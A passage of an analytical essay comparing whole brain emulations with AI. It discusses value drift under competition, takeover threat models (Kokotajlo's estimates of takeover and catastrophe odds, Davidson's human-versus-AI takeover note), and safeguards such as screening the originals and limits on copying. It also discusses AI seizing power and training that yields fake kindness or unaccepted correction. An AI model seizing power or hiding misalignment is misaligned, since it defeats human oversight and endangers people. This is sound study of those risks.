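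Bostrom argues that only coordinated control could rule out such futures. Minds that value play might live on their savings for a while, but they would be a shrinking minority unless a singleton stopped the others from outgrowing them. A singleton needn't be a world government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code that spreads everywhere, for instance by having its followers favour one another. Another of his examples is an upload who achieves world domination, so a singleton could easily be worse than the competition it prevents.

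Hanson expects much the same competition and welcomes it. He thinks the dominant world culture is drifting into dysfunction because it has too little variety and faces too little selection. He expects world population to fall within decades, bringing a long pause in innovation. He also expects small, fertile groups such as the Amish, who double about every twenty years, to take over within a few centuries. Digital minds could prevent this by multiplying quickly and trying many ways of life, and the ways that succeed would spread. Parents accept that their children will change the culture, and Hanson sees no good reason to deny digital descendants the same freedom. He says keeping them servile and tied to present human values looks a lot like slavery.

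Hanson and Bostrom disagree less about what competition does than about whether its effects are bad. Hanson considers a culture healthy if it can last and spread, so a culture of tireless workers who never laugh might qualify. One of his readers imagines showing the future to a Stone Age hunter. The hunter would find a modern city baffling but would recognise families, love and beauty in it. He would see nothing to care about in a world of spotless, empty houses kept by machines that only want to clean.

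Hanson has a point about slavery, but he conflates two kinds of control. A law that stopped the engineer from altering her own mind would wrong her, but a limit on how many copies anyone could start would restrict her much less and would also weaken selection. She might not be free without such laws either, because lenders and owners would decide whose copies to pay for, and Hanson himself expects investors to look for people with pliable values.

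### Parts that nobody copied

All of this assumes that the engineer's copy was accurate, and the first emulations may not be. Modellers need both a map of her wiring and the rules for how neurons respond to signals and change with experience. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, researchers understand the responses fairly well, since these take only milliseconds. They know much less about changes over hours and days, because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys the tissue, so they can't image the same synapse again later.

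An emulation that left out slow changes in the brain might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If it included them but got them slightly wrong, the effect might resemble that of long-term drug use. The copy would be recognisably the same person, but with different moods and a different personality.

Modellers can leave the unknown parts of an emulation adjustable and use machine learning to train the whole system until it behaves properly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, warns that it is much easier to find a part that works than to find the part a human brain uses. It describes a hypothetical emulation who is just like a person over thirty seconds, then slowly diverges as her artificial learning rules take over.

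One commenter on the post uses "t-human" for a model that behaves like a person for *t* seconds, and suggests that some errors might cancel out like random noise. The author instead expects whole pieces of the brain's behaviour to be missing or distorted. A copy might fail to form new concepts or to feel dread when it is warranted, and such errors would compound.

Training a network to predict a person's behaviour could also produce something more capable than the person and quite unlike them inside, a risk that *Alignment as uploading with more steps* attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting the engineer is harder than acting like her, because a program has to work out how likely each of her possible actions is rather than just do one of them. The post proposes making prediction easier by giving the network recordings from the person's brain, then supplying older and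 older recordings as training goes on. It also proposes starting with an untrained network, so that if training failed, the result would probably not start out much smarter than the person.

High running costs would give owners another reason to rely on imitation. They could train a small, cheap network to copy an expensive emulation's behaviour. The 2026 post on the AI transition suggests this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that the network would capture how the emulation's beliefs develop over months or years.

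Ordinary business practice could hide a copy's failure to stay human-like. If owners start a copy each morning and delete her each evening, they would never see a problem that appears on the fourth day. Clients might trust the model for years, until somebody gave a copy a job that required her to stay on for months, such as running the servers.

### Is it harmful to try?

The case against emulation research is that it could do harm long before anyone emulates a person. The 2026 post argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain well before they can reproduce a whole one. AI developers could take a useful piece, such as the cortex's method of learning, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The resulting system would have some of the brain's abilities but not a person's conscience.

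The author would welcome a complete and faithful emulation, despite the risks, because the emulated person would have human values and might help protect people from dangerous AI. But solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would make matters worse, and the author expects most projects that make progress to end up there. Working in secret would be unlikely to help, since a project large enough to succeed would probably leak.

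Some companies are already studying the brain for ideas about how to build AI. *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Flourish is reverse-engineering real neurons to build AI that needs far less power, and that it raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation.

One commenter objects that AI companies are making rapid progress without any help from brain emulation. The author replies that people want emulations because a human brain can do things AI can't, and an emulation would put those abilities into a computer. That is a good reply, but it gets weaker as AI improves. If AI overtakes people at most work before anyone can emulate a mouse, human emulations will have few abilities left to add. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward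 by only about a day. The figure is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion much.

Steven Byrnes, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), shares the worry about partial understanding but still wants researchers to map more brain wiring. In his theory, the cortex and several other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specific circuits, including those that give rise to human social instincts. A wiring map of the cortex mostly shows what a person has learned, so he thinks it would reveal little about how they learned it. He thinks a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far more informative, because each circuit there does its own job.

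In the discussion of the 2026 post, Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the few thousand groups of neurons in this part of the brain each year, so covering them all would take centuries at that rate. Marblestone and Payne also point out, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, that the pieces of cortex mapped so far omit the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

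Byrnes and the post's author agree that a project to emulate a whole person would probably do harm. They disagree mainly about mapping by itself. The author thinks publishing a map would make partial emulations easier for anyone to build. Byrnes replies that researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and that one more map would add little.

Byrnes's argument is stronger if his division of the brain is roughly right, though he presents that division as his own theory, not as a consensus. A modeller who could reproduce the cortex but had to guess at the deep circuits might build a worker who learned like the engineer but did not care about people as she does. Studying those circuits first would make that mistake less likely.

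### How long could anyone rely on it?

An emulation whose synapses never change might pass as human for minutes. One with slightly wrong learning rules might do so for days or months, and its makers could find out only by running it and watching. Ordinary human life is the best evidence of how an accurate copy would change. People change a great deal between twenty and eighty, but they keep recognisably human motives. It seems reasonable to expect the same of the engineer for fifty years or so of her own experience, if she has company and nobody edits her. Those fifty years would take ten calendar years at five times human speed and about two days at 10,000 times.

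Competition would be weak if governments restricted copying and editing and if wages stayed well above running costs. A trait that slightly reduced a worker's output could then survive for centuries, limited mainly by how long and how fast each copy ran.

Strong competition could change the population of copies long before any one copy had drifted far. With monthly rounds of copying, a trait that left its owners with 5% fewer successors each round would be rare in under eight years, and editing could remove it sooner. People should therefore not assume that a typical digital worker still has human motives more than a few years after copying becomes cheap. She might still have the engineer's face, jokes for clients and childhood memories, because these would take too few resources to keep for competition to remove them.

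## Are human-like minds safer than alien ones?

Even if the engineer's copies keep their human motives, whether they are safer than alien minds depends on how likely each kind of mind is to seize power and how much harm it would do afterwards. A copy might be quick to rebel but then govern decently, while an alien mind that hardly ever rebels might destroy everything people care about if it did. If takeovers by copies were twice as likely but did a tenth of the harm, the expected harm from copies would be a fifth of that from alien minds.

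### Bostrom's case for emulations

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers three possible reasons for preferring emulations to AI, and has doubts about each.

One reason emulations might be safer is that people would have a better idea of what they can do. A manager could guess how long an emulated engineer needs to check a bridge design, and that she will miss more at the end of a long day. Bostrom points out that experience with human minds would be less useful once owners began to improve hers, because nobody knows how a human mind would respond to the changes. He thought careful programmers might design an AI whose behaviour they could predict before and after an upgrade. But companies train their AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and understand the results only partly. Emulations therefore have a bigger advantage here than he allowed, at least until somebody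 edits them.

Emulations would also start with human motives, if the copying was accurate enough to preserve them. Bostrom isn't sure how much safer this would make them, since people can be selfish, untrustworthy and cruel, and an emulation would inherit human aggression and desire for power. Even if employers chose someone of exceptional virtue, it would be hard to predict how that person would behave after waking up inside a computer, becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to rule the world. Bostrom grants that an emulation would be more likely than an AI to want recognisably human things, but says this "might or might not be reassuring", depending on one's view of human nature.

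In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one participant suggests elephants as a better model than people because they are intelligent but don't hunt or make war. Another replies that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Employers could make the same mistake by assuming that an engineer who has been gentle in an ordinary office would be gentle in any setting.

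Bostrom's third reason is that emulations might change the world more slowly, which would give people more time to correct mistakes. Emulations would use computers less efficiently than a well-designed AI, so there might be less spare hardware for them to expand into. An AI might also use all the available computers to form one enormous intellect, whereas emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers.

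This is probably the weakest of the three. An emulation that is 95% finished may be useless to an employer, but a finished one could do almost any office job, in as many copies as there are computers to run them. The reading group's notes also mention an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulations. Plenty of hardware will probably be available when the first emulation is finished, so it could be copied very rapidly.

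*Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a post on the Extropy mailing list, offers another argument for emulations. Societies have long used police, markets and other incentives to get unreliable people to work together, and could use the same methods on emulations, whereas nobody could police a single superintelligent AI. The post adds a caveat about huge numbers of copies of one person, but employers would have strong reasons to create those copies.

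### Would it help to have emulations first?

Even if emulations were safer than AI, creating them first would not remove the danger from AI, because somebody could still build it later. Bostrom therefore counts two dangerous transitions on this path. If the first has a probability *p* of ending in disaster, and the second has a probability *q* once the world has survived the first, the total risk is

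*p* + (1 − *p*)·*q*

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, and introducing emulations first carries a 10% risk. To break even, emulations would have to reduce the later risk from AI from 20% to about 11%.

Emulations might be able to work out how to build AI safely. Bostrom imagines a team six months ahead of its rivals that creates patient, cooperative emulations running at 100,000 times human speed. The emulations would have 50,000 years of their own time to work on the problem before the rivals caught up. Eth (2018), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more confident than Bostrom that emulations should come first, partly because he expects them to be faster and more intelligent than the people who would otherwise build AI. He also stresses that emulations would have compassion, which an AI based only loosely on the brain would not automatically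 have.

Bostrom accepts that emulations would probably make the later transition safer, but finds it very unclear whether that would outweigh the added risk from the emulations themselves. The fifty-thousand-year example also has a weakness, since the emulations might not stay human-like for that long.

AI will almost certainly come before detailed brain emulation. Saad (2025) says such emulation has made modest progress compared with AI and may be decades away. Comparing the two is still useful because developers can make AI more or less like people, and employers may one day choose between an AI and an emulation for the same job.

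### Four candidates for the same job

A thought experiment in a LessWrong discussion separates the chance of a takeover from its consequences. Its author appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of AI Futures Project. He has argued elsewhere that rule by intelligent octopuses would carry a substantial risk of extinction, because human groups constantly compete for power and octopuses might do the same.

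In the thought experiment, a company uploads a randomly chosen American, runs her at a thousand times human speed and makes a billion copies. The copies work throughout the economy, and an automatic process makes them more capable every week. After a few years they are effectively running the world, and could take control from the companies and governments that created them if they wanted to. Later versions replace the American with a random person from the past 10,000 years, then an intelligent octopus from an alternative Earth, and finally an artificial neural network with no evolutionary history.

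For each candidate, the author estimates how likely it is to seize power and how likely an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The last column of the table shows the second estimate divided by the first. If a catastrophe could happen only through the copies seizing power, this is the chance of catastrophe once they have done so.

| Who is copied | Seizes power | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, given a seizure of power |
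|---|---|---|---|
| Modern American | 90% | 15% | 17% |
| Person from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Intelligent octopus | 98% | 75% | 77% |
| Artificial neural network | 98% | 95% | 97% |

The second set of estimates may assume that a seizure has already happened, but the figures are so similar that this hardly matters. Almost all of the difference in risk between the American and the neural network comes from what they would do with power. Even if the network were no more likely than the American to seize power, the chance of a catastrophe would be 87%.

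The author calls these gut feelings. They come from looking at conquests, genocides and coups, and at milder cases, such as tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. The author infers that when one side has all the power, a difference in values usually turns out badly for the other side, and a bigger difference turns out worse.

The 90% for the American is weak evidence about an ordinary emulated workforce, because the copies in this story already run everything and all come from one person whom nobody chose for her character. The figure should be much lower for a workforce made from a thousand people who could watch one another. The gap between the first column and the last two is more informative, because it suggests that human-likeness matters more for surviving a takeover than for preventing one.

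Someone in the discussion objected that the story has little to do with AI. A person enslaved by a company will of course take over the world if she gets the chance and it would end her slavery. An AI might have no such grievance, and the weekly training might make it enjoy its work. This is a good objection to using the story as evidence about AI, but it supports the high figure for the engineer's copies, who might well consider themselves enslaved. A contented alien worker could therefore be less likely to take over than a resentful human one.

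### What would it cost to spare everyone else?

Another participant doubted the 75% for the octopuses and suggested swapping the roles, so that copies of a human run a planet of intelligent octopuses. After taking power, the human could leave the octopuses alone and lose almost nothing, and most people would surely do so. The participant compared killing them to exterminating all the wildlife on Earth to gain a penny.

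A mind that could expand into space might lose very little by showing mercy. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a ruler could leave the whole planet to its inhabitants and still have nearly everything. Even a very slight wish to be kind would be enough for it to spare them.

The writer who described the four cases answered that powerful groups have often refused to make concessions even when they had little to lose. In factory farming, for example, people could spare animals a great deal of suffering for a small increase in the price of meat, but mostly they don't. The writer added that octopuses might not share the human idea that strangers with different values deserve a place of their own. The other participant replied that people already spend a lot on protecting wildlife and succeed more often where it is cheap. The writer then conceded that the original answer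 had probably been a bit too pessimistic.

The penny comparison leaves out security. If a new ruler spared the people who created it, they could create a rival. That risk would be the main drawback of mercy in the early years, before the ruler's position was safe, and it might be large. A mind that still feared losing might not be generous, even if it could be once it was certain of victory.

This argument depends on the ruler caring about others at least a little. A person nearly always does, and an octopus that raised its young in groups might. A neural network built only to solve puzzles might not care at all. But a network trained on human writing could have picked up some concern for people, and if so, the author may have been wrong to rank it below the octopus. One participant warned that an AI trained too cleverly for obedience might lose ordinary decency and become willing to kill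 someone for a penny.

### Could a human ruler be worse?

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, questions whether a human ruler would be better than an AI one, as people who fear an AI takeover usually assume. He considers a person who uses AI to seize power, but an emulation who seized power would also be a human ruler.

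Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than people do, because the two acquire their characters differently. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still learn during their lives that they can sometimes benefit from treating others badly. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour. They can also watch a model far more closely than a parent can watch a child, and can even read some of its reasoning.

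In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader objects that people also talk more nobly than they act. An AI that behaves generously in an experiment has no rent to pay and nothing to spend its winnings on. Once AI agents face the same temptations as people, they may behave much as people do. The same reader suggests that they might still behave better, because an AI company could lose the trust of millions of customers over one model's misconduct. Big restaurant chains often give more reliable service than small ones because they, too, have more reputation to lose.

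Davidson himself has doubts about whether the good behaviour will last. Developers are running out of human writing to train on, so more training will take place in automated environments that reward finishing a task. He suggests that an AI might come to want to solve difficult problems, use resources efficiently, or avoid seeing a clock that shows it is running late. Such an AI could be an excellent worker, but if it took over, it might fill the future with problem-solving that has no value to anybody.

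Another reader thinks Davidson's argument would hold only if companies trained AI mainly by imitation, with some light training in good manners. Companies now rely heavily on rewards for correct answers, so his comparison looks less favourable to AI than when he wrote it. The comparison also doesn't cover AI systems that people deliberately train to be ruthless, for instance for war.

### The minds that would seize power

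Davidson accepts that the comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would seize power. Comparing an average person with an average AI would be misleading, because most people would not seize power and many AI systems might not either. Among those that would, AI may be worse, because we know much less about the range of values AI could have than about the range of human values.

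A numerical example shows why. In it, every mind has a score for how good its values are, and human and AI scores each follow a bell curve. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, because developers train for good behaviour, but their standard deviation is 3, because training sometimes goes badly wrong. Any mind that scores below −2 seizes power if it gets the chance.

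For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cut-off *c* is

μ − σ·φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − μ)/σ

φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The cut-off is two standard deviations below the human average but only one below the AI average.

| | Human minds | AI minds |
|---|---|---|
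| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Share that would seize power | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those who would | −2.4 | −3.6 |

In this example, the typical AI mind is better than the typical human one, but AI minds vary more. As a result, they are seven times as likely as humans to seize power, and the AI minds that seize it have worse values than the humans who do.

Davidson replies that human character also varies enormously, and that people who would seize power are likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative or callous. A single bell curve may not capture such people. Suppose 99% of people are as before, but 1% are cruel, with an average score of −8. All of the cruel people would seize power, along with 2% of everyone else. Cruel people would then make up almost a third of those who would seize power, and that group's average score would fall from −2.4 to −4.1, worse than the AI's −3.6. The average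 across all humans would barely change, from 0 to −0.08.

This reversal requires very few cruel people. With the other numbers fixed, the two kinds of usurper are equally bad when about 0.6% of people, or one in 160, are cruel. At that rate, a company that copied a thousand ordinary people without checking their characters would copy about six cruel ones on average.

In this example, human minds are less dangerous overall than AI minds despite the cruel minority, because only about 3% of humans would seize power, compared with 16% of AI minds. If we multiply the chance of a takeover by how bad the usurper's values are, AI is about four times worse. The cruel minority would have to grow to about 6.5% for the two to be equally dangerous. Davidson could be right that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, even if AI is the greater danger overall.

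### Good aims without restraint

Davidson thinks a single score misrepresents the problem, because a mind with good aims might still seize power. A person who wants to cure every disease might see elections as an obstacle, while someone who wants only a bigger house might never break the law to get it. Whether a mind seizes power depends more on its restraint, meaning its respect for law, property and other people's choices, than on its aims.

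To see how much this matters, we can give each mind a second score for restraint and assume that the least restrained 2% of humans and 16% of AI minds seize power. The scores from the first illustration, without the cruel minority, now measure only how good a mind's aims are. The result depends on the correlation between restraint and good aims. At 0, restraint is unrelated to aims, while at 1, the least restrained minds always have the worst aims and the result is the same as with a single score.

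| Correlation between restraint and good aims | Average aims of humans who seize power | Average aims of AI minds that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The AI usurpers have better aims than the human ones if the correlation is below about 0.45, and worse aims if it is higher. The correlation could differ between people and AI. Davidson expects it to be fairly strong in people, because the callousness that lets someone overthrow a government also tends to make them a bad ruler. If it were 1 for people and 0.25 for AI, the human usurpers' aims would average −2.4 and the AI usurpers' aims −0.1.

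The link between being kind and accepting correction may be weaker in AI. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so training an AI to accept correction might fail even where training it to be kind succeeds. But the same developers teach both with the same methods. If they failed to notice that the AI had not learned to accept correction, they may also have failed to notice that its kindness was fake. Nobody has measured this correlation in AI systems that can seize power, since no system has done so, and the comparison could depend on it.

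The number of different minds matters as well. In the illustration with the cruel minority, a workforce copied from a thousand people would include copies of about 33 who would seize power if they could, ten of them cruel, and copies of the other 967, who would not. If one AI model held every job and its copies acted alike, there would be an 84% chance that none would try to take over and a 16% chance that all would. Takeover attempts would be almost certain in the human workforce, but they would be much easier to defeat than an attempt by every copy of the AI model.

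### Can good people be trusted with everything?

These scores are based on the assumption that an ordinary person's values would be safe to put in charge. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether this is true by applying a common argument about AI to humans.

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that value is fragile. He thinks a very powerful mind with nearly the right goals could still produce a worthless future if it lacked one important value. For example, a mind that cared about happiness but didn't mind boredom might find the best experience and repeat it forever.

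Two minds with slightly different goals usually agree in everyday life because they choose from a short list of familiar options. For example, both would rather build a hospital than burn one down. A mind with almost unlimited power can search through far more options and pick the one that best fits its own goals. That option may be so strange that the other mind sees no value in it. Researchers call this effect "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable when people aim for it.

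Carlsmith notes that this argument applies to humans too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with a machine that gave people wonderful experiences of things that weren't happening. By Yudkowsky's standards, they too would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, get on well with negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might remove all life from it.

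He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with railway lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share track through the middle of the network, so a passenger making a short journey there can take any of them. But passengers who take different lines to the end may finish on opposite sides of the map.

According to Carlsmith, nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would eventually agree if they all thought for long enough. People also want many things for themselves and their families, and more thought wouldn't necessarily change that. Two selfish people could have identical characters and still want incompatible futures, as two ambitious copies of the engineer would.

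Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can safely trust anyone else with great power, or even their own future self, who might have changed after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that only wanted paperclips. He also mentions a reply to Yudkowsky by the researcher Katja Grace. She argues that human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, but programs that learn to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

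How much a small difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. Suppose you value a future only if it contains both happiness and beauty, and you consider an even split ideal. Say the future's value to you is the square root of happiness times beauty, where the two shares add up to 1. A ruler who prefers a 60:40 split still gives you 98% of the maximum value. One who prefers 90:10 gives you 60%, and one who doesn't care about beauty at all gives you nothing.

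Most people seem to value the same things, such as family, freedom, comfort and knowledge, but rank them differently. A different ranking does less harm than leaving one of them out, which an alien mind is more likely to do. This is the best reason to prefer a human ruler who means well, but it is a weak reason to prefer a selfish one. A ruler who cares only about his own happiness leaves out everyone else's, and they could end up with as little as they would under an alien mind.

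### A question of power as much as values

Carlsmith thinks the argument goes wrong by asking who could be trusted as a dictator over everything. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because nobody has enough power to ignore the rest. On this view, the safety of a copied workforce would depend less on copying an admirable person than on preventing any one person's copies from taking control.

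One commenter on the essay warns against treating every newcomer with different values as a threat. Population growth also adds people with different values and reduces each existing person's share of power. Yet most people are better off in a world of eight billion than in one of 800 million, because they gain from other people's work and ideas. The commenter thinks adding billions of AI systems could also benefit people, as long as the systems were part of human society and did not form an alliance against people.

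That condition might be easier for emulations to meet. They would already have friends, a language and a nationality, and they might side with their compatriots against other emulations. An alien mind would start with no such ties, though developers could give it some by training it on human writing and putting it to work among people. But emulations would also share an interest in protection from deletion, which no biological person has, and that interest could unite them despite their other divisions.

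Carlsmith adds that dividing power among several minds is not enough if none of them cares about people. A dozen alien AI systems with different goals might bargain peacefully and still have no reason to leave people any land or energy. Minds with good values also need enough power to protect those values. Like Dearnaley, one participant in the LessWrong discussion of the four candidates doubted that today's ways of keeping the peace would work on anyone far more capable than the rest. The participant expected them to fail badly against someone three to ten times as capable as others. Fast copies of a kind person could gain that much of an advantage as easily as an alien AI could.

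### Cruelty and indifference

An alien mind would have no reason to hate anybody. If it killed everyone, it would probably do so because people were in the way or might build a rival. A human ruler, however, may want his enemies to suffer. Davidson counts this strongly against human takeovers, since sadism and revenge could lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

He also sees a reason for hope, because much human cruelty is a means to an end, such as frightening rivals or seizing land. A ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less need for cruelty and might behave better once he felt secure. This seems plausible when the motive is greed but not when it is revenge, because someone who has long wanted to punish his enemies may wait until he no longer needs anyone's approval.

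Several readers of Davidson's note thought he had underestimated the risk of extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Another replied that nobody knows what people would do with absolute power, since nobody has ever had it. Hitler protected his inner circle while committing genocide, but he needed their help. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI that suited him better, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

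The first reader thought that people would still want other people around. Those who want to be loved or feared want this from human beings, and might not be satisfied with imitations. As long as some people survive, their situation might also improve one day, while extinction would end that possibility. This is a strong point in favour of most human rulers, though a tyrant who never died could delay any improvement for an extremely long time.

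An emulated ruler's need for company would not protect biological people, because she could get love, admiration and fear from other emulations, who would be as human as she was. She would not need farms or breathable air, and she might see biological people as distant relatives occupying valuable land. She would still have a human conscience, though, and might remember having parents with bodies.

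Choosing between a small chance of cruelty and a near-certainty of indifference is partly a moral question. Suppose that alien rulers always leave an empty universe, worth 0, and that human rulers produce either a good future, worth 1, or a cruel one, worth −*k*. If the chance of cruelty is *p*, human rulers have the higher expected value when *k* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a 1% chance of cruelty, *k* would have to be above 99 to make alien rulers preferable. The threshold falls to 9 at a 10% chance, and to about 2.3 at 30%, which is roughly the share of cruel usurpers in the earlier illustration. Someone who thinks a century of torture is far worse than a century of happiness is good could reasonably prefer indifference even if cruelty is fairly unlikely. The calculation is also too favorable to human rulers, since many who were not cruel would still govern badly.

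Emulation technology would make *k* larger. In the past, tyrants could no longer hurt their victims once they had died. A ruler who held somebody's saved file could restore her as often as he liked, run her at high speed and make thousands of copies to punish. If emulations are conscious, one vindictive person with a large data centre could cause more suffering than any regime in history. Dearnaley considers uploading a greater danger than AI because of human selfishness and the desire for power, but cruelty may be a better reason to agree with him.

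Even an indifferent alien mind might use torture. It might threaten to hurt people to control somebody who cared about them, and carry out the threat to make the next one believable. It might also run painful experiments on emulations because the results were useful, as people keep hens in cages without disliking them. The suffering would stop when it was no longer useful, whereas a sadist would have no such reason to stop.

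An AI trained on human writing might fall somewhere in between. It could learn kindness from that writing, but also the idea that mistreated servants take revenge. Davidson expects developers to avoid rewarding sadism or vengefulness, and they can at least test for such traits and train against them. Emulations would have a full set of human emotions from the start, and their owners might then give them reasons to want revenge. An emulated engineer who had spent years under threat of deletion, and had seen her owner erase copies she considered friends, might seize power only to free the others. She would then have to decide what to do with the owner and with everyone who had used the work without asking who did it.

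## What could reduce the risks?

The engineer's owner could have prevented such a revolt most easily before he scanned her. He can make as many workers as he likes from her file, but they all start with her character.

### Choosing the originals

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to upload with deciding "what sort of god we would like to have". They would borrow from NASA's selection of its first astronauts rather than hold a popular vote. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 could apply. The project would reject people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. It would also exclude its own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. Long, deliberately tedious questionnaires would then discourage half-hearted applicants. The remaining candidates would live with one another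 and the researchers for as long as funding allowed, so that staff could see how they behave when they stop trying to impress and anyone with doubts had time to withdraw.

The ideal person to copy is kind, sociable and averse to conflict, and cares more about justice than power. Screening for these traits would reduce ambition and cruelty among the originals. If 20 of 1,000 originals would seize power given a safe opportunity, a test that caught 90% of them would leave two. In a workforce of a trillion, those two would still have about two billion copies.

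The test might also catch far fewer than nine in ten. Successful candidates gain a form of immortality, so a manipulative candidate has a strong incentive to be charming for a year. The staff also can't observe how somebody would use power she has never had, and in the leadership experiments honesty gave no clear protection against the effects of power. Selecting for aversion to conflict is questionable too, because an engineer who hates arguments is less likely to revolt but more likely to approve an unsafe bridge. It might be better to look for people who have refused an improper order when refusing harmed their own interests, since a record like that is hard to fake. Few employers would want ten thousand workers like that, so a regulator would probably have to require employers to select them.

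### Using many different people

Feygin and colleagues propose uploading several people from different cultures, partly because the public would find familiar emulations easier to accept, and partly so that the volunteers would have others in the same position to turn to. If possible, they would include a team of AI safety researchers, who could help contain an emulation that went wrong. A workforce of different people is also much more likely than copies of one person to include someone who refuses to hide a safety problem, such as a crack in a bridge.

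Making emulations from a wider variety of people would cost more. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that scanning one brain and copying it would probably take fewer resources than scanning many, and that engineers would only have to make one emulation run efficiently. Suppose each scan costs $1 billion. Using a thousand originals instead of ten would then cost an extra $990 billion, which is about $1 per worker in a workforce of a trillion but $99 million per worker in a workforce of ten thousand. Employers would therefore use the fewest originals in the early years, when the workforce is small and governments are writing the first laws. Sandberg (2014) also expects in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may become the templates for many emulations.

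A government could limit the share of posts filled by copies of any one original, starting with jobs where a single refusal matters most, such as guards, auditors and server administrators. With a limit of 5%, each workforce would need at least twenty originals. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make the related proposal that several groups in society should jointly control any automated army or police force. Neither rule would help much if all the originals came from one university department, or if one official wrote the briefing notes that all the guards read each morning.

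### Limiting the number of copies

In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the same two philosophers, Shulman and Bostrom, imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit births, because some parents would otherwise have thousands of children they couldn't support. They conclude that similar limits on creating digital minds need not be discrimination. A government could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs.

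A basic income shows why some limit would be necessary. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million citizens $20,000 a year, at a total cost of $200 billion, and then lets copies claim too. A copy costs $100 a week to run, or $5,200 a year, so she can live on the payment without working. If the budget is fixed, each new copy reduces everyone's payment, but copies can still live on it until about 28 million of them have joined and everybody receives $5,200. Most people in a rich country could not live on that amount.

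A bond worth ten years of running costs would be $52,000 for each copy. It would discourage owners from starting ten thousand engineers and protect the engineers from being abandoned when a contract ends. However, it would also favour rich owners, who could keep making copies after everyone else had stopped. Permits would fix the total number of copies but make the permit holders very powerful.

Either limit would require inspectors to find hidden copies. Hanson thought controls on copying would need strong surveillance, and Bostrom and Shulman accept this. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any computer, including a private one, that could hold a digital mind, and may need a service like child protection for minds that outsiders can't see. Digital inspectors could report any crime and then forget everything else they saw, like the treaty inspectors Shulman proposed.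 That would protect privacy only if people could trust whoever decides what counts as a crime.

Fines and prison sentences would not deter a superorganism whose members accept deletion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest acting against the group's goals or its creators instead, for example by closing the project that the copies were ready to die for. This power would need strict limits, because a government could also use it against any movement whose members cared more about the movement than about themselves.

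### One original, one vote

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. In an imaginary referendum, a country with 10 million biological voters is deciding whether to give protected farmland to data centres, and 60% of those voters oppose it. The country also has 20 million copies, made in equal numbers from a hundred citizens who died when they were scanned. The copies of ninety of these citizens are in favour, and the copies of the other ten are against.

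| Voting rule | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each copy | 22 million | 8 million | 73% |
| One vote for each original | 4,000,090 | 6,000,010 | 40% |
| One third of all voting weight for digital minds | 8.5 million | 6.5 million | 57% |

The compromise in the last row still gives the copies what they want. In this example, the result changes once digital minds have more than 20% of the voting weight.

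Giving each copy a vote would also let people buy elections. At $100 per copy per week, a party 100,000 votes behind could spend about $10 million to start enough loyal copies on Monday to win on Thursday. Its opponents would do the same, and the richer side would win.

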